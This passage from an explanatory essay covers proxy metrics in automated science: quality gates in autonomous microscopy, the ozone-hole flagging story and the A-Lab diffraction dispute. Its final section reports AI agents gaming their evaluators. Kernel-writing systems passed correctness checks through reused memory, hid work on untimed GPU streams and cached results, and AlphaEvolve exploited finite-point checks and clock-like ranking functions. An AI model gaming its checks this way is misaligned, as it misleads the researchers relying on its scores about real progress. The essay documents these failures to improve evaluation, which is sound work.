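4. Wherever the predicted resemblance falls below a threshold, the program sets the acquisition function to zero. It then picks the best of the remaining settings for the next experiment.

In their tests the resemblance formula is the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), a common way of comparing images. Leaving out some small constants that prevent division by zero, it is the product of three factors:

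luminance = 2m₁m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)

contrast = 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

structure = c / (s₁s₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average intensities of the two signals, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and c is their covariance, which is high when the signals rise and fall together. Software calculates the index for many small windows and averages the results. The index runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 only if the two signals are identical (*DSSIM*, 2022).

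The SSIM index also reduces a comparison to a single number, so it can mislead too. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) reports that it can give unexpected and sometimes undefined results, even for real images. For spectra, one problem is that the index penalizes differences in brightness. A spectrum with the same shape as the reference but four times the intensity has luminance and contrast factors of 8/17 and a structure factor of 1, which gives an index of about 0.22. Peak-finding would work on that spectrum, but a threshold of 0.3 would exclude it unless the spectra had been rescaled first. In a search for bright emitters, the threshold could exclude the best candidates.

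### Tests on artificial spectra

Harris and colleagues first tried the method on computer-generated spectra. Each setting x produced a spectrum with a single bell-shaped peak, whose height was

y = (A + Bx) sin(10x) + C

with A = 0.5, B = −1.2 and C = 0.5. They added heavy noise for x between 0.7 and 1, so the heights that the scalarizer extracted there were wrong. The aim was to reconstruct the whole curve, so the program always measured where the model was least certain. Dual-GP could measure only where the predicted SSIM was at least 0.3.

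After 50 steps, the ordinary search had taken many of its measurements in the noisy region and reconstructed the curve poorly. Dual-GP had identified and avoided that region, and its estimates of A, B and C approached the true values sooner.

A reference spectrum helps only if people can say beforehand what a good spectrum looks like. *More Trustworthy Bayesian Optimization of Materials Properties* notes that sample quality can be hard to define for a machine even when scientists recognize it easily. Harris and colleagues therefore ran a version in which an expert scored the spectra. They changed the constants to A = 0.3, B = −1 and C = 0.5 and randomly distorted the spectra for x between 0.3 and 0.6. After every nine measurements, the expert scored the new spectra from 1 to 10, and the program then searched only where it predicted a score above 3. Within 50 steps, it had located the distorted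 region almost exactly, at 0.3 to 0.59, and it again estimated the constants better than the ordinary search did.

Both tests made the method's task easier because the researchers built the form of the equation into the model. The model had to find only three constants, so it could fill in an excluded region from measurements made elsewhere. Laboratories seldom know the equation in advance, and without it, they can't know what is in a region they avoid measuring. In the noise test, the tallest true peak for x between 0 and 1 is inside the excluded region, at x = 1, and has a height of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the tallest peak outside it.

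### A replay of real film growth

The third test used records from pulsed laser deposition, in which laser pulses knock material off a target and onto a heated surface. An earlier automated experiment had grown films of tungsten diselenide, nominally one molecular layer thick, while varying the pressure, the temperature and the laser energy on each of two targets. Each film's score was the height of the main peak in its Raman spectrum divided by the peak's width. The spectrum shows how the atoms in a film vibrate. The search succeeded but kept returning to conditions that produced poor films. With only tens of samples spread over four variables, the model's predictions remained uncertain almost everywhere, so the algorithm favoured exploring.

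Harris and colleagues tested Dual-GP without growing new films. They treated the final model from the earlier experiment as the truth and compared how quickly three strategies could reconstruct it. To supply the human scores, they ranked 108 of the Raman spectra by quality and fitted a Gaussian process to the rankings. Dual-GP could sample only where the predicted quality was above 7 for the first 50 steps and above 5 after that. Each strategy started from the same 10 samples and ran for 200 steps, covering 0.4% of the 50,625 possible combinations of settings.

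Dual-GP reconstructed the earlier model closely and improved rapidly in the first 50 steps. Random sampling came second. The ordinary search, which again measured wherever uncertainty was highest, barely improved over all 200 steps because it kept sampling high pressures and the edges of the laser-energy range.

Dual-GP beat both random sampling and the other search, though the other search was a weak comparison because it did worse than random sampling. The larger limitation is that the test used a model of the Raman score as its ground truth. The result therefore shows that expert judgement can help a program learn that score efficiently, but not that the score described the films well. The quality rankings also drew on 108 spectra from a completed experiment, and a laboratory starting on a new material would have no comparable data.

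### When the odd spectrum is the discovery

None of these tests included the hybrid compounds, and it isn't clear that Dual-GP would help with them. The gate can mark a score as unreliable, but it doesn't recover the missing shoulder or second peak. If the reference were a clean single peak, the gate might steer the search away from the asymmetric spectrum and others like it, which would be a mistake for anyone looking for white light.

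That may be acceptable when people already know what they want. The method comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, whose *Quality-Aware Autonomous Experimentation with Active Oversight for Enhanced Optimization* promotes it for improving materials for electronics, solar cells and semiconductors. The method is riskier in exploratory work, where the scalarizer may fail on a spectrum because the spectrum contains something new.

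Liu and another group of co-authors acknowledged this later in 2024, in *Scientific Exploration with Expert Knowledge (SEEK) in Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy with Active Learning* (Pratiush, Funakubo et al.). They point out that a spectrum without a peak is probably just noisy, and that a designer can plan for it. Spectra with several peaks or inverted ones are harder to foresee and "may indicate new physics". SEEK includes a gate much like Dual-GP's, adapted for deep kernel learning, and the researchers suggest that its predictions could also direct people to places that deserve a closer look.

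The experiments tested only the steering. The sample was a lead titanate film, in which some domains are polarized perpendicular to the surface (c-domains) and others parallel to it (a-domains). The microscope detected only the perpendicular part of the polarization, so c-domains gave open hysteresis loops and a-domains gave closed ones. The gate used SSIM to compare each loop with a wide-open reference loop. Other versions of SEEK used the initial image to restrict the search to c-domains or to the walls between domains. The table gives the share of measured loops that were clearly open (area above 0.2).

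| Search | Stored data | Live microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3% | 17% |
| Gate based on spectra | 10% | 48% |
| c-domains only | 34% | 22% |
| Domain walls only | not tested | 57% |

The gate about tripled the yield of open loops in both settings. But the scalarizer works correctly on closed loops, reporting an area near zero. The gate selected for what the researchers already wanted, and they measured success by the same criterion. These figures show that a gate can focus a search, but not whether it would find or miss a new phenomenon.

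### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is a well-known example of software setting aside readings that turned out to be important. In the popular version, which NASA scientists who worked on the data dispute, a computer program spent years deleting a NASA satellite's low ozone readings as errors, and NASA noticed the hole only after British scientists published their ground measurements in May 1985.

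The satellite's instruments measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. To calculate ozone from these measurements, the program had to assume how ozone varies with height. It used 21 standard profiles with totals between 200 and 650 Dobson units, as Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. (One unit is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure.) The program could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them.

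The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim asked NASA about the story that its software had deleted low ozone readings, and printed McPeters's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). According to McPeters, the software flagged totals below 180 units as possible errors but never discarded data. He blamed the myth on a colleague who did not work on ozone processing at the time and gave a wrong answer on a television programme.

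Processing was running months behind, so the team did not reach the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. It then noticed a sudden increase in flags and compared the satellite's readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's reading was the gold measure, but it was wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths. New readings from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August, and the British paper appeared between those two dates.

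These accounts come from people explaining their own delay, but the abstract supports them. Gavin Schmidt had often repeated the popular story before he checked it. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he concluded that poor communication between research groups mattered more than overconfidence in an algorithm. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, was less forgiving. In an oral-history interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters maintain that the NASA team found the problem within hours.

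Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls an earlier clue. As a young programmer on NASA's ozone team in 1978, Kleespies mapped where the software had failed to process satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One type of failure, ozone below a lower limit, occurred mainly over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without resolving the matter.

NASA's lower limit resembles the gate in Dual-GP, since both treat unfamiliar data as suspect. But the satellite kept measuring Antarctica regardless of the flags, so once the team had extended the standard profiles to lower totals, it could reprocess the same observations and map the hole. A search that sets its acquisition function to zero in a suspect region stops measuring there, which leaves no data to reprocess and little chance of correcting the gate. A laboratory could reduce this risk by reserving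 a few experiments for excluded settings and, as Kleespies did, mapping where the flags cluster.

### One spectrum, several maps

A gate does not help when every spectrum is normal but the scalarizer measures the wrong part of it. In *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment (hAE) in STEM-EELS*, Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues (2024) studied clusters of indium oxide nanoparticles with an electron microscope. The beam excites plasmons, which are collective oscillations of electrons, and different plasmons absorb different amounts of energy. One band of the spectrum maps an oscillation that extends across a whole cluster, another maps oscillations at the particles' edges, and a third maps oscillations inside the particles.

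Integrating the spectrum over one band therefore means choosing which phenomenon to look for. The choice also affects the path of the search. When the researchers gradually shifted the limits of integration, the next proposed measurement jumped between several separate groups of locations. They attribute this to the model rating many locations as about equally promising, so that a small change in the score was enough to change which one it selected.

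Kalinin's two maps of one specimen, described earlier, illustrate the same point. One uses the 0.52–0.70 electronvolt band and the other uses the 0.8–1.0 electronvolt band, and both are accurate. He trained his controllers on the lower band and used the higher one only for comparison. He calls the lower band an operational target because linking it to a particular plasmon would require separate calibration.

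He also kept each controller's evaluation separate from the controller. A live system could set aside some spectra to check its predictions, but that would use up measuring time, and a controller that repeatedly uses the same small set can become good at predicting that set alone. Kalinin therefore withheld 300 test responses from the controllers and also recorded how close each controller came to the strongest response anywhere in the data. He needed both measures because, with a random forest as the model, searching for strong responses found stronger ones, while searching to reduce uncertainty gave better predictions across the specimen.

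This kind of evaluation can catch a controller that raises its reward without learning anything, because the hidden responses are independent of the controller. But it can't catch a poor choice of band, because the scalarizer computes those responses by integrating over the same band the controller used.

### What another metric would have chosen

Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023), in *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, proposed the *counterfactual scalarizer*, a way to directly examine the scalarizer, the formula that reduces each spectrum to one number. Although the search algorithm receives only that number, the microscope saves the whole spectrum. An analyst can take the spectra collected up to a given step, reduce them with a different formula, refit the model and see where the system would have measured next. If the location is the same, the choice of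 formula made no difference at that step; otherwise, someone has to decide which formula better represents the target.

The comparison works for only one step at a time because there is no record of what would have happened after a different choice. If the microscope had measured a different location at step 20, it would have collected a different spectrum, and every later decision would have been based on different data.

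The researchers also tested whether measurements chosen for one metric are useful for learning about another. In stored data from a lead titanate film, a program chose 200 locations using the area of the hysteresis loop. The researchers then used the same locations to train models of the loop's height and of the coercive field, the voltage needed to reverse the polarization, and compared the predicted maps with the true ones using SSIM. Predictions of loop height improved in much the same way as predictions of loop area, but predictions of the coercive field followed a slightly different course. Liu and colleagues think this is because area and height both depend mainly on how much polarization remains once the voltage is off, while the coercive field has a different physical origin.

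The same audit would suit a search over the hybrid compounds. An analyst could rescore the spectra by the width or asymmetry of the emission, instead of the wavelength of the tallest peak, and see whether the search would still have treated the materials at 415 and 418 nanometres as near-duplicates. This requires the laboratory to have kept its spectra and someone to think of a suitable second metric. The audit also can't cover settings that the search avoided, because they have no spectra to reanalyse.

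## The A-Lab and its automated diffraction analysis

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders and uses software to judge whether each attempt has worked. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. They also published the X-ray patterns behind the successes. In early 2024, chemists at Princeton University and University College London published a reanalysis of those patterns, concluding that the A-Lab had not found any new materials.

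### From a powder to a yield

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, and checked them against similar calculations from Google DeepMind. It kept compounds that were predicted to be stable or very nearly stable and had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large catalogue of known crystals.

Robots weigh and mix powdered ingredients, heat the mixture in a furnace for four hours, grind the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal and reinforce one another only at certain angles, so the raw observation, a plot of intensity against angle, shows sharp peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. A powder often contains several crystalline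 substances, or *phases*, whose peaks overlap.

A neural network trained on simulated patterns first proposes which phases are present. The developers simulated the targets' patterns from calculated structures rather than supplying measured ones. Such calculations overestimate crystal volume by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks, so the developers trained further models to correct for this.

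The software then checks the proposal with *Rietveld refinement*, a standard method for fitting powder patterns. It starts with a list of crystal structures that might be in the sample and calculates the pattern they would produce together. It then adjusts the amount of each phase, the dimensions of its crystal lattice, the widths of the peaks and other parameters until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

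R_wp = √[Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs²]

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. The fitted amounts give each phase's share of the sample by weight. Refinement adjusts only the structures on the list, so a good fit doesn't show that no other list would fit as well.

An expert normally decides which parameters to adjust and when, and looks at the plot to see what the fit has missed. The A-Lab used a reinforcement-learning agent to make the adjustments, rewarding it for lowering R_wp in few steps. Szymanski and colleagues trained this agent on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. They tested it on three mixtures of two known powders, and it recovered roughly the right proportions.

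The A-Lab measured success by a single number, the yield, which is the target's share of the sample by weight. For each target, it tried up to five recipes from models trained on published syntheses. If none gave a yield above 50%, an active-learning algorithm used the results to propose further recipes until one exceeded that threshold or there were none left to try.

The calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ needed this second stage. At 1,100 °C, the first four recipes produced glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, the reactions stalled at two intermediate compounds that would release almost no energy by combining into the target. The algorithm tried new combinations of ingredients that might avoid those intermediates. One of them reacted by a different route and had a 75% yield at 1,000 °C, so the search stopped.

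### Four kinds of error

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines 43 products: the 41 in the headline claim and two more that the A-Lab team made by reheating samples with human help. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample even by the A-Lab's own analysis. The paper classifies the errors in the other 36, many of which had more than one.

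| Error found by Leeman and colleagues | Syntheses (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound is already known | 3 |

At least one of these errors affected 35 of the 36. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which the critics thought the A-Lab had convincingly made. It wasn't new either, because mineralogists had described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team submitted its paper.

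The A-Lab's model for the barium zirconium tin oxide Ba₂ZrSnO₆ was one of the poor fits, leaving several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known phases, two of which were unreacted starting materials. The largest phase, at 44% by weight, was a barium tin oxide with no zirconium. Only 21% was a phase with the same overall composition as the target, and its atoms were arranged differently. If this fit is right, the yield was below the threshold even when that phase is counted as the target, and the A-Lab should have kept looking for a recipe.

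### Atoms that share a site

The most common error involved *compositional disorder*, in which two or more elements randomly occupy the same set of positions in a crystal. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same structure, and in a mixed crystal of the two, the lattice is still regular but any given metal position may hold either sodium or potassium. In an ordered compound, each element has its own positions, which often adds peaks to the diffraction pattern or changes the heights of existing ones.

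Crystallographers describe disorder by treating a position as, say, three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. The calculations behind the Materials Project can't place a fraction of an atom, so every compound in the database is ordered. A known disordered material can therefore appear there as an ordered compound that nobody has reported. Leeman and colleagues think this happened with two-thirds of the syntheses in their table.

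One of these was Mg₃NiO₄. The Materials Project predicts a version of the rock-salt structure in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra diffraction peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak, and the structure file that the A-Lab team published for this sample showed the two metals mixed at random. The critics then checked the composition from the width of the crystal's repeating unit, which in a random mixture changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The width is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, which matches the 3:1 ratio of magnesium to nickel in the recipe. The product was almost certainly an ordinary solid solution of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for decades.

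In that case, the pattern was evidence against the prediction, but the pattern for Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ provides little evidence either way. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted ordered structure and a disordered one known since the 1980s produce nearly identical patterns. The critics fitted the data well with the known compound and some tin oxide.

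X-ray patterns can also leave the composition in doubt. The predicted pattern of the calcium nickel phosphate CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost the same as that of a known phosphate with nickel in place of the calcium, so the pattern can't be used to confirm that any calcium entered the crystal. The A-Lab's scans began at 10 degrees, so they didn't cover the peak at 9.3 degrees that would reveal ordering in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄.

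Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that a claim to have made a new material needs evidence that the new structure fits the data better than any mixture of known ones, not just that it fits well. It usually also needs a separate measurement of which elements are present. Most methods for measuring composition average over a large part of the sample, so they work best when it is nearly pure. The 50% threshold let the A-Lab stop while a sample was still a mixture, which made it harder to confirm a new material this way.

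The critics counted only three of the A-Lab's 58 targets, or 5%, as correctly made, and all three were already known. Their own fits were of lower quality because they used data recovered from published plots, and they didn't present those fits as definitive. They also left open whether another method could produce the ordered compounds.

### The reply and the 2026 correction

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, first raised his objections on social media soon after the paper appeared. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he also wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He explained that the team wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what people could do with its data afterwards. This is a fair defence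 of the engineering, but it doesn't support the claim to have made 41 new compounds, which depends on the identifications being right.

*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. It had dropped the remaining compound from the original 41 because the training data had included it by mistake, which left 57 targets and a success rate of 63%. The critics' table also counts 36 syntheses, but the set is different because it includes the two products made with human help and leaves out products with yields below half.

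The correction also said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The original version had said that its authors knew of no previous synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected supplement covers 42 products, including the two made with human help and the four inconclusive ones. For 38 of them, it lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related material.

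For each of the 36 upheld successes, the team says it could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This is a better test than the A-Lab's own because the team also tried to explain the peaks with other known phases. It shows that the target was present but doesn't establish that the sample was pure, and the corrected paper acknowledges that many samples contain prominent by-products. The paper also says that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively but is generally reliable about which phase makes up most of a sample.

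### What the two sides disagree about

The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. That rule removes much of the disagreement over whether the syntheses worked. For example, the critics' own fit for the magnesium titanium nickel oxide MgTi₂NiO₆ consists of a known disordered compound and 2% nickel oxide. This is a 98% yield under the A-Lab team's rule, but the critics' rule makes it a failure because nothing shows that the magnesium and nickel are ordered as predicted.

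In the critics' table, 16 of the 36 syntheses have only errors related to ordering, while 18 have very poor fits. So roughly half of the dispute is about what should count as the target, and the rest is about whether the data support the identification at all. The division isn't exact, because the group of 16 includes three calcium phosphates, including CaNi(PO₃)₄, whose composition the critics also doubt.

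Only better analysis or further measurements can settle the argument over the data. The manual reanalysis partly settles it, although the original team did it using the same X-ray scans. Four cases remain inconclusive because the target's pattern is too similar to those of other known phases.

The choice of definition depends on the purpose. The A-Lab team wanted to find out whether calculations can identify compounds that a laboratory can make. Since the calculations can't represent disorder, an ordered database entry can reasonably stand for a disordered material with the same composition and basic structure. Leeman and colleagues object that ordering affects magnetism, electrical conduction and catalysis, so a prediction about an ordered compound may not hold for the disordered one. They are right that the looser definition can't support a claim of discovery when the disordered compound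 is already known. Someone who wanted the predicted compound for its properties would also need the stricter definition.

### Misrepresentation with little optimization

Thirty of the 36 upheld successes came from recipes that the models had derived from the literature. The A-Lab chose those recipes before it had any yield figures for the target, so it did not find them by searching for high yields. The problem is therefore mainly misrepresentation, where the yield figure does not describe what the instrument recorded, rather than over-optimization. The critics could find it by examining the diffraction patterns, without comparing weak and strong optimization.

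The active-learning algorithm improved the yield for nine targets, six of which initially had zero yield. It stopped at the first recipe with a yield above 50%, so it optimized the metric only weakly. One of its successes was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only synthesis for which the critics' table lists no error.

Repeated attempts still left some room for false successes. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes for 57 targets, about six for each, and one apparent success was enough to count a target as made. Suppose the software wrongly reported a yield above 50% for one failed recipe in ten. If the mistakes were independent, five failed recipes would produce at least one false success 41% of the time. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the A-Lab's actual error rate in this way, but the effect would make the success rate for targets less reliable than the analysis of any single sample.

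The refinement agent also optimized a proxy, R_wp. A structure with lower symmetry has more parameters to adjust, so it can match a pattern closely without being correct. R_wp also can't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. A completely missed peak may add no more to the misfit than many slightly misshapen peaks, but it can mean that the model lacks a whole phase. Over-optimizing R_wp would produce close fits with wrong structures, but half of the fits in the critics' table were very poor, which suggests that the agent's usual problem was failing to lower the misfit enough.

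A wrong identification could affect later experiments even without strong optimization. The A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients and used them to skip recipes whose outcome it could predict, which sometimes eliminated up to 80% of the possible experiments. One entry is a reaction of potassium carbonate with manganese oxide to form KMn₃O₆. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab's sample of KMn₃O₆ was more likely one or more known layered oxides. If so, the record the algorithm used to plan experiments contained an error.

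A low yield also doesn't show what went wrong. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single reward falls both when a laboratory chooses the wrong experiment and when it carries out the right one badly. Every attempt to make the calcium chromium phosphate CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed, and the A-Lab team measured the elements in one product to find out why. The ratio of phosphorus to metal was 0.37, compared with 0.66 in the starting mixture, because much of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace.

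### Listing every explanation that fits

Ceder's group has since built a tool, Dara, that addresses several of the critics' objections (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). Dara looks for every combination of phases that could explain a pattern, starting with structures that contain the right elements. These come mainly from databases of measured crystals, which include disordered ones. Dara eliminates unlikely candidates with a quick comparison of peaks, then runs Rietveld refinement on each remaining phase. It adds a second phase to the promising ones and keeps adding phases until another no longer improves the fit enough or the combination contains five. It groups phases that X-rays can't distinguish and reports all the combinations that fit about equally well.

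When a chemist tries to make a predicted compound, Dara can check the compound's calculated structure against the diffraction pattern alongside the known alternatives. If the calculated structure and a known one both fit, Dara flags the ambiguity so that someone can measure the composition. This does more than a quality gate, which only marks a result as suspect.

One of the group's samples contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen. Dara found four explanations, with R_wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main phases, but the third phase was a silicon oxide in one and various cobalt compounds in the others. Each of these could explain the same small peak. The differences in fit were too small to justify choosing one, as software that reported only the best fit would have done.

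Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 products of solid-state reactions made in the A-Lab. Its top answer accounted for every peak in 15 of the patterns, compared with 16 for a human expert and 7 for Jade, a widely used commercial program. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the two scores are not independent. Accounting for every peak also doesn't prove that the phases are correct, as the sample with four explanations shows. The researchers ran a stricter test on 20 mixtures of known powders, for which the right answers were certain. From eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 correctly and Jade identified 18, but these mixtures were simpler than most reaction products.

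If a sample contains a structure that isn't on Dara's list of candidates, the program returns nothing or a poor fit, as it did for some disordered oxides of lithium, manganese and titanium. Dara also sometimes proposes metallic lithium or sodium, which would react quickly in the open air where the instrument operates. A chemist would reject those answers at once, but Dara has no information about how the sample was made.

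The A-Lab now uses Dara. For *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory heated every pair of 46 common ingredients, a total of 1,035 reactions. Dara produced 1,950 refinements from the X-ray scans, and human experts rated the quality of each one on a three-level scale. The team chose each temperature by a fixed rule instead of searching for high yields, and recorded failed and incomplete reactions along with the successful ones.

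Expert review on this scale takes time, and Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people must analyse every sample. Walters and colleagues published the raw scans with the refinements and the experts' ratings, so anyone who doubts an identification can repeat the analysis on the original data instead of data recovered from a plot.

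## AI research agents scored by automatic evaluators

The A-Lab's search could change a recipe but not the software that analysed the product. An AI agent that writes and runs code can often affect how its work is measured. If its score is the running time of a program, it can write a faster program or one that keeps working after the timer has stopped. The second option improves the proxy, measured time, without improving the target, actual speed. This is the causal Goodhart failure described earlier, and it becomes adversarial when the agent works against the people who set the test.

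Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, treats the evaluator as part of the research system and calls it the component most exposed to gaming, because the system directly optimizes its scores. According to the paper, such a system may disappoint because it proposes few good candidates or because its evaluator's scores differ from the candidates' true quality, which nobody can compute in practice. A longer search can make up for a shortage of good candidates, but it can also increase the harm from a poor evaluator.

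### Programs that beat the timer

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels, and KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks that test how well language models write them. Each task includes a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The test software checks that the new kernel's output matches the reference program's and reports how many times faster the kernel ran.

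In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and a few of 50 times or more. Outsiders could not reproduce the results. Later that month the company admitted that its program had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting how the test software handled memory, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

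*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained on KernelBench, explains how reused memory can defeat a correctness check. The test software ran the reference program first, then gave the new kernel the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output passed because the rest was already there. Running the new kernel before the reference closed the loophole.

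Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana then examined the benchmark itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). Their agents achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when tasks with known flaws were excluded. More than 80 of the 200 tasks had at least one flaw, such as outputs that were all very close to zero, outputs that barely changed when the input changed, or a reference program that did needless work.

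Two of their examples show what a flawed task can do:

- One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row by one number. The reference program didn't use this shortcut. A kernel that did was 51 times faster.
- Another task ends with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list has only one entry, so the answer is always 1. A kernel that simply returned 1.0 was 124 times faster.

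Lange and colleagues describe both kernels as cheating, but both give the right answer to the task as written. The speed-up mostly reflects a mistake by the person who wrote the task. So the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 shows how far the benchmark overstated useful progress, not how often the agents evaded a check. The two averages also cover different sets of tasks.

Programs that evade the evaluator can account for a large share of results. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write fast kernels for graphics processors. These processors can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but the timer measured only the main one. In the initial version, 82 of 250 generated programs (33%) moved work to other streams, so the timer stopped before the work was done. The apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. The researchers changed the timer to wait for every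 stream. They also found programs that stored earlier results and returned them when the same memory address came up again.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reported the same kinds of behaviour a year later. Its test software now shifts the memory addresses on every repetition, counts the running threads, and checks that the program has computed its output. Each measure targets a known trick, so a clean result doesn't rule out others.

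Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, with varied inputs and several ways of measuring time. Their agents still produced real speedups on it, of up to 2.5 times for the forward pass (computing a network's output). For some simple operations, the speedup shrank on input sizes that the agents had not optimized for. The agents had not cheated in those cases, but the score covered only some of the conditions in which people would use the kernel.

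### Loopholes in mathematical scores

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, looks for mathematical objects with extreme properties, such as the densest packing of a set of shapes. A language model edits a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the model then edits the better programs further. The program usually searches for the object within a fixed time limit and is scored on the best one it finds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

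They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. This happened partly because some evaluators checked only finitely many points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many. Suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it falls to −1 halfway between them. Checking the halfway points as well would catch it, but cos(4πx) would pass the new test. In a blog post copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the four authors, also blames degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate solutions.

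*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an example from geometry. Geometers repeatedly apply an operation called a blow-up to a shape to remove its singular points, such as sharp corners and self-crossings. To prove that the process ends, they look for a *ranking function*, a quantity that drops at every step and can't drop forever. In its first few runs searching for such a function, AlphaEvolve used information that amounted to a clock, such as the number of exceptional divisors (new pieces that the blow-ups create) so far. The negative of that number drops at every step whether or not the shape is getting simpler, so it can score perfectly without showing that the process ends. The remedy was to examine apparent perfect scores closely, some of which came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

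Mathematicians have one advantage over the kernel writers because their search produces a definite object that anyone can test again with a slower and stricter method. The score that guides the search therefore doesn't have to decide whether the result counts. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored arrangements by distances rather than by the number of touching cylinders. The distance-based score rewards small improvements, which made the search faster and more successful. An arrangement of nearly touching cylinders could score well, but an exact check at the end would reject it.

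### An audit of AI scientist systems

The results of machine-learning research can rarely be checked exactly. An *AI scientist system* proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a paper, and a reader may see only the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failings: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and picking results after seeing the test scores.

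The task was invented so that no language model could have been trained on it. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, labelled by whether it satisfies a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a method that predicts the label.

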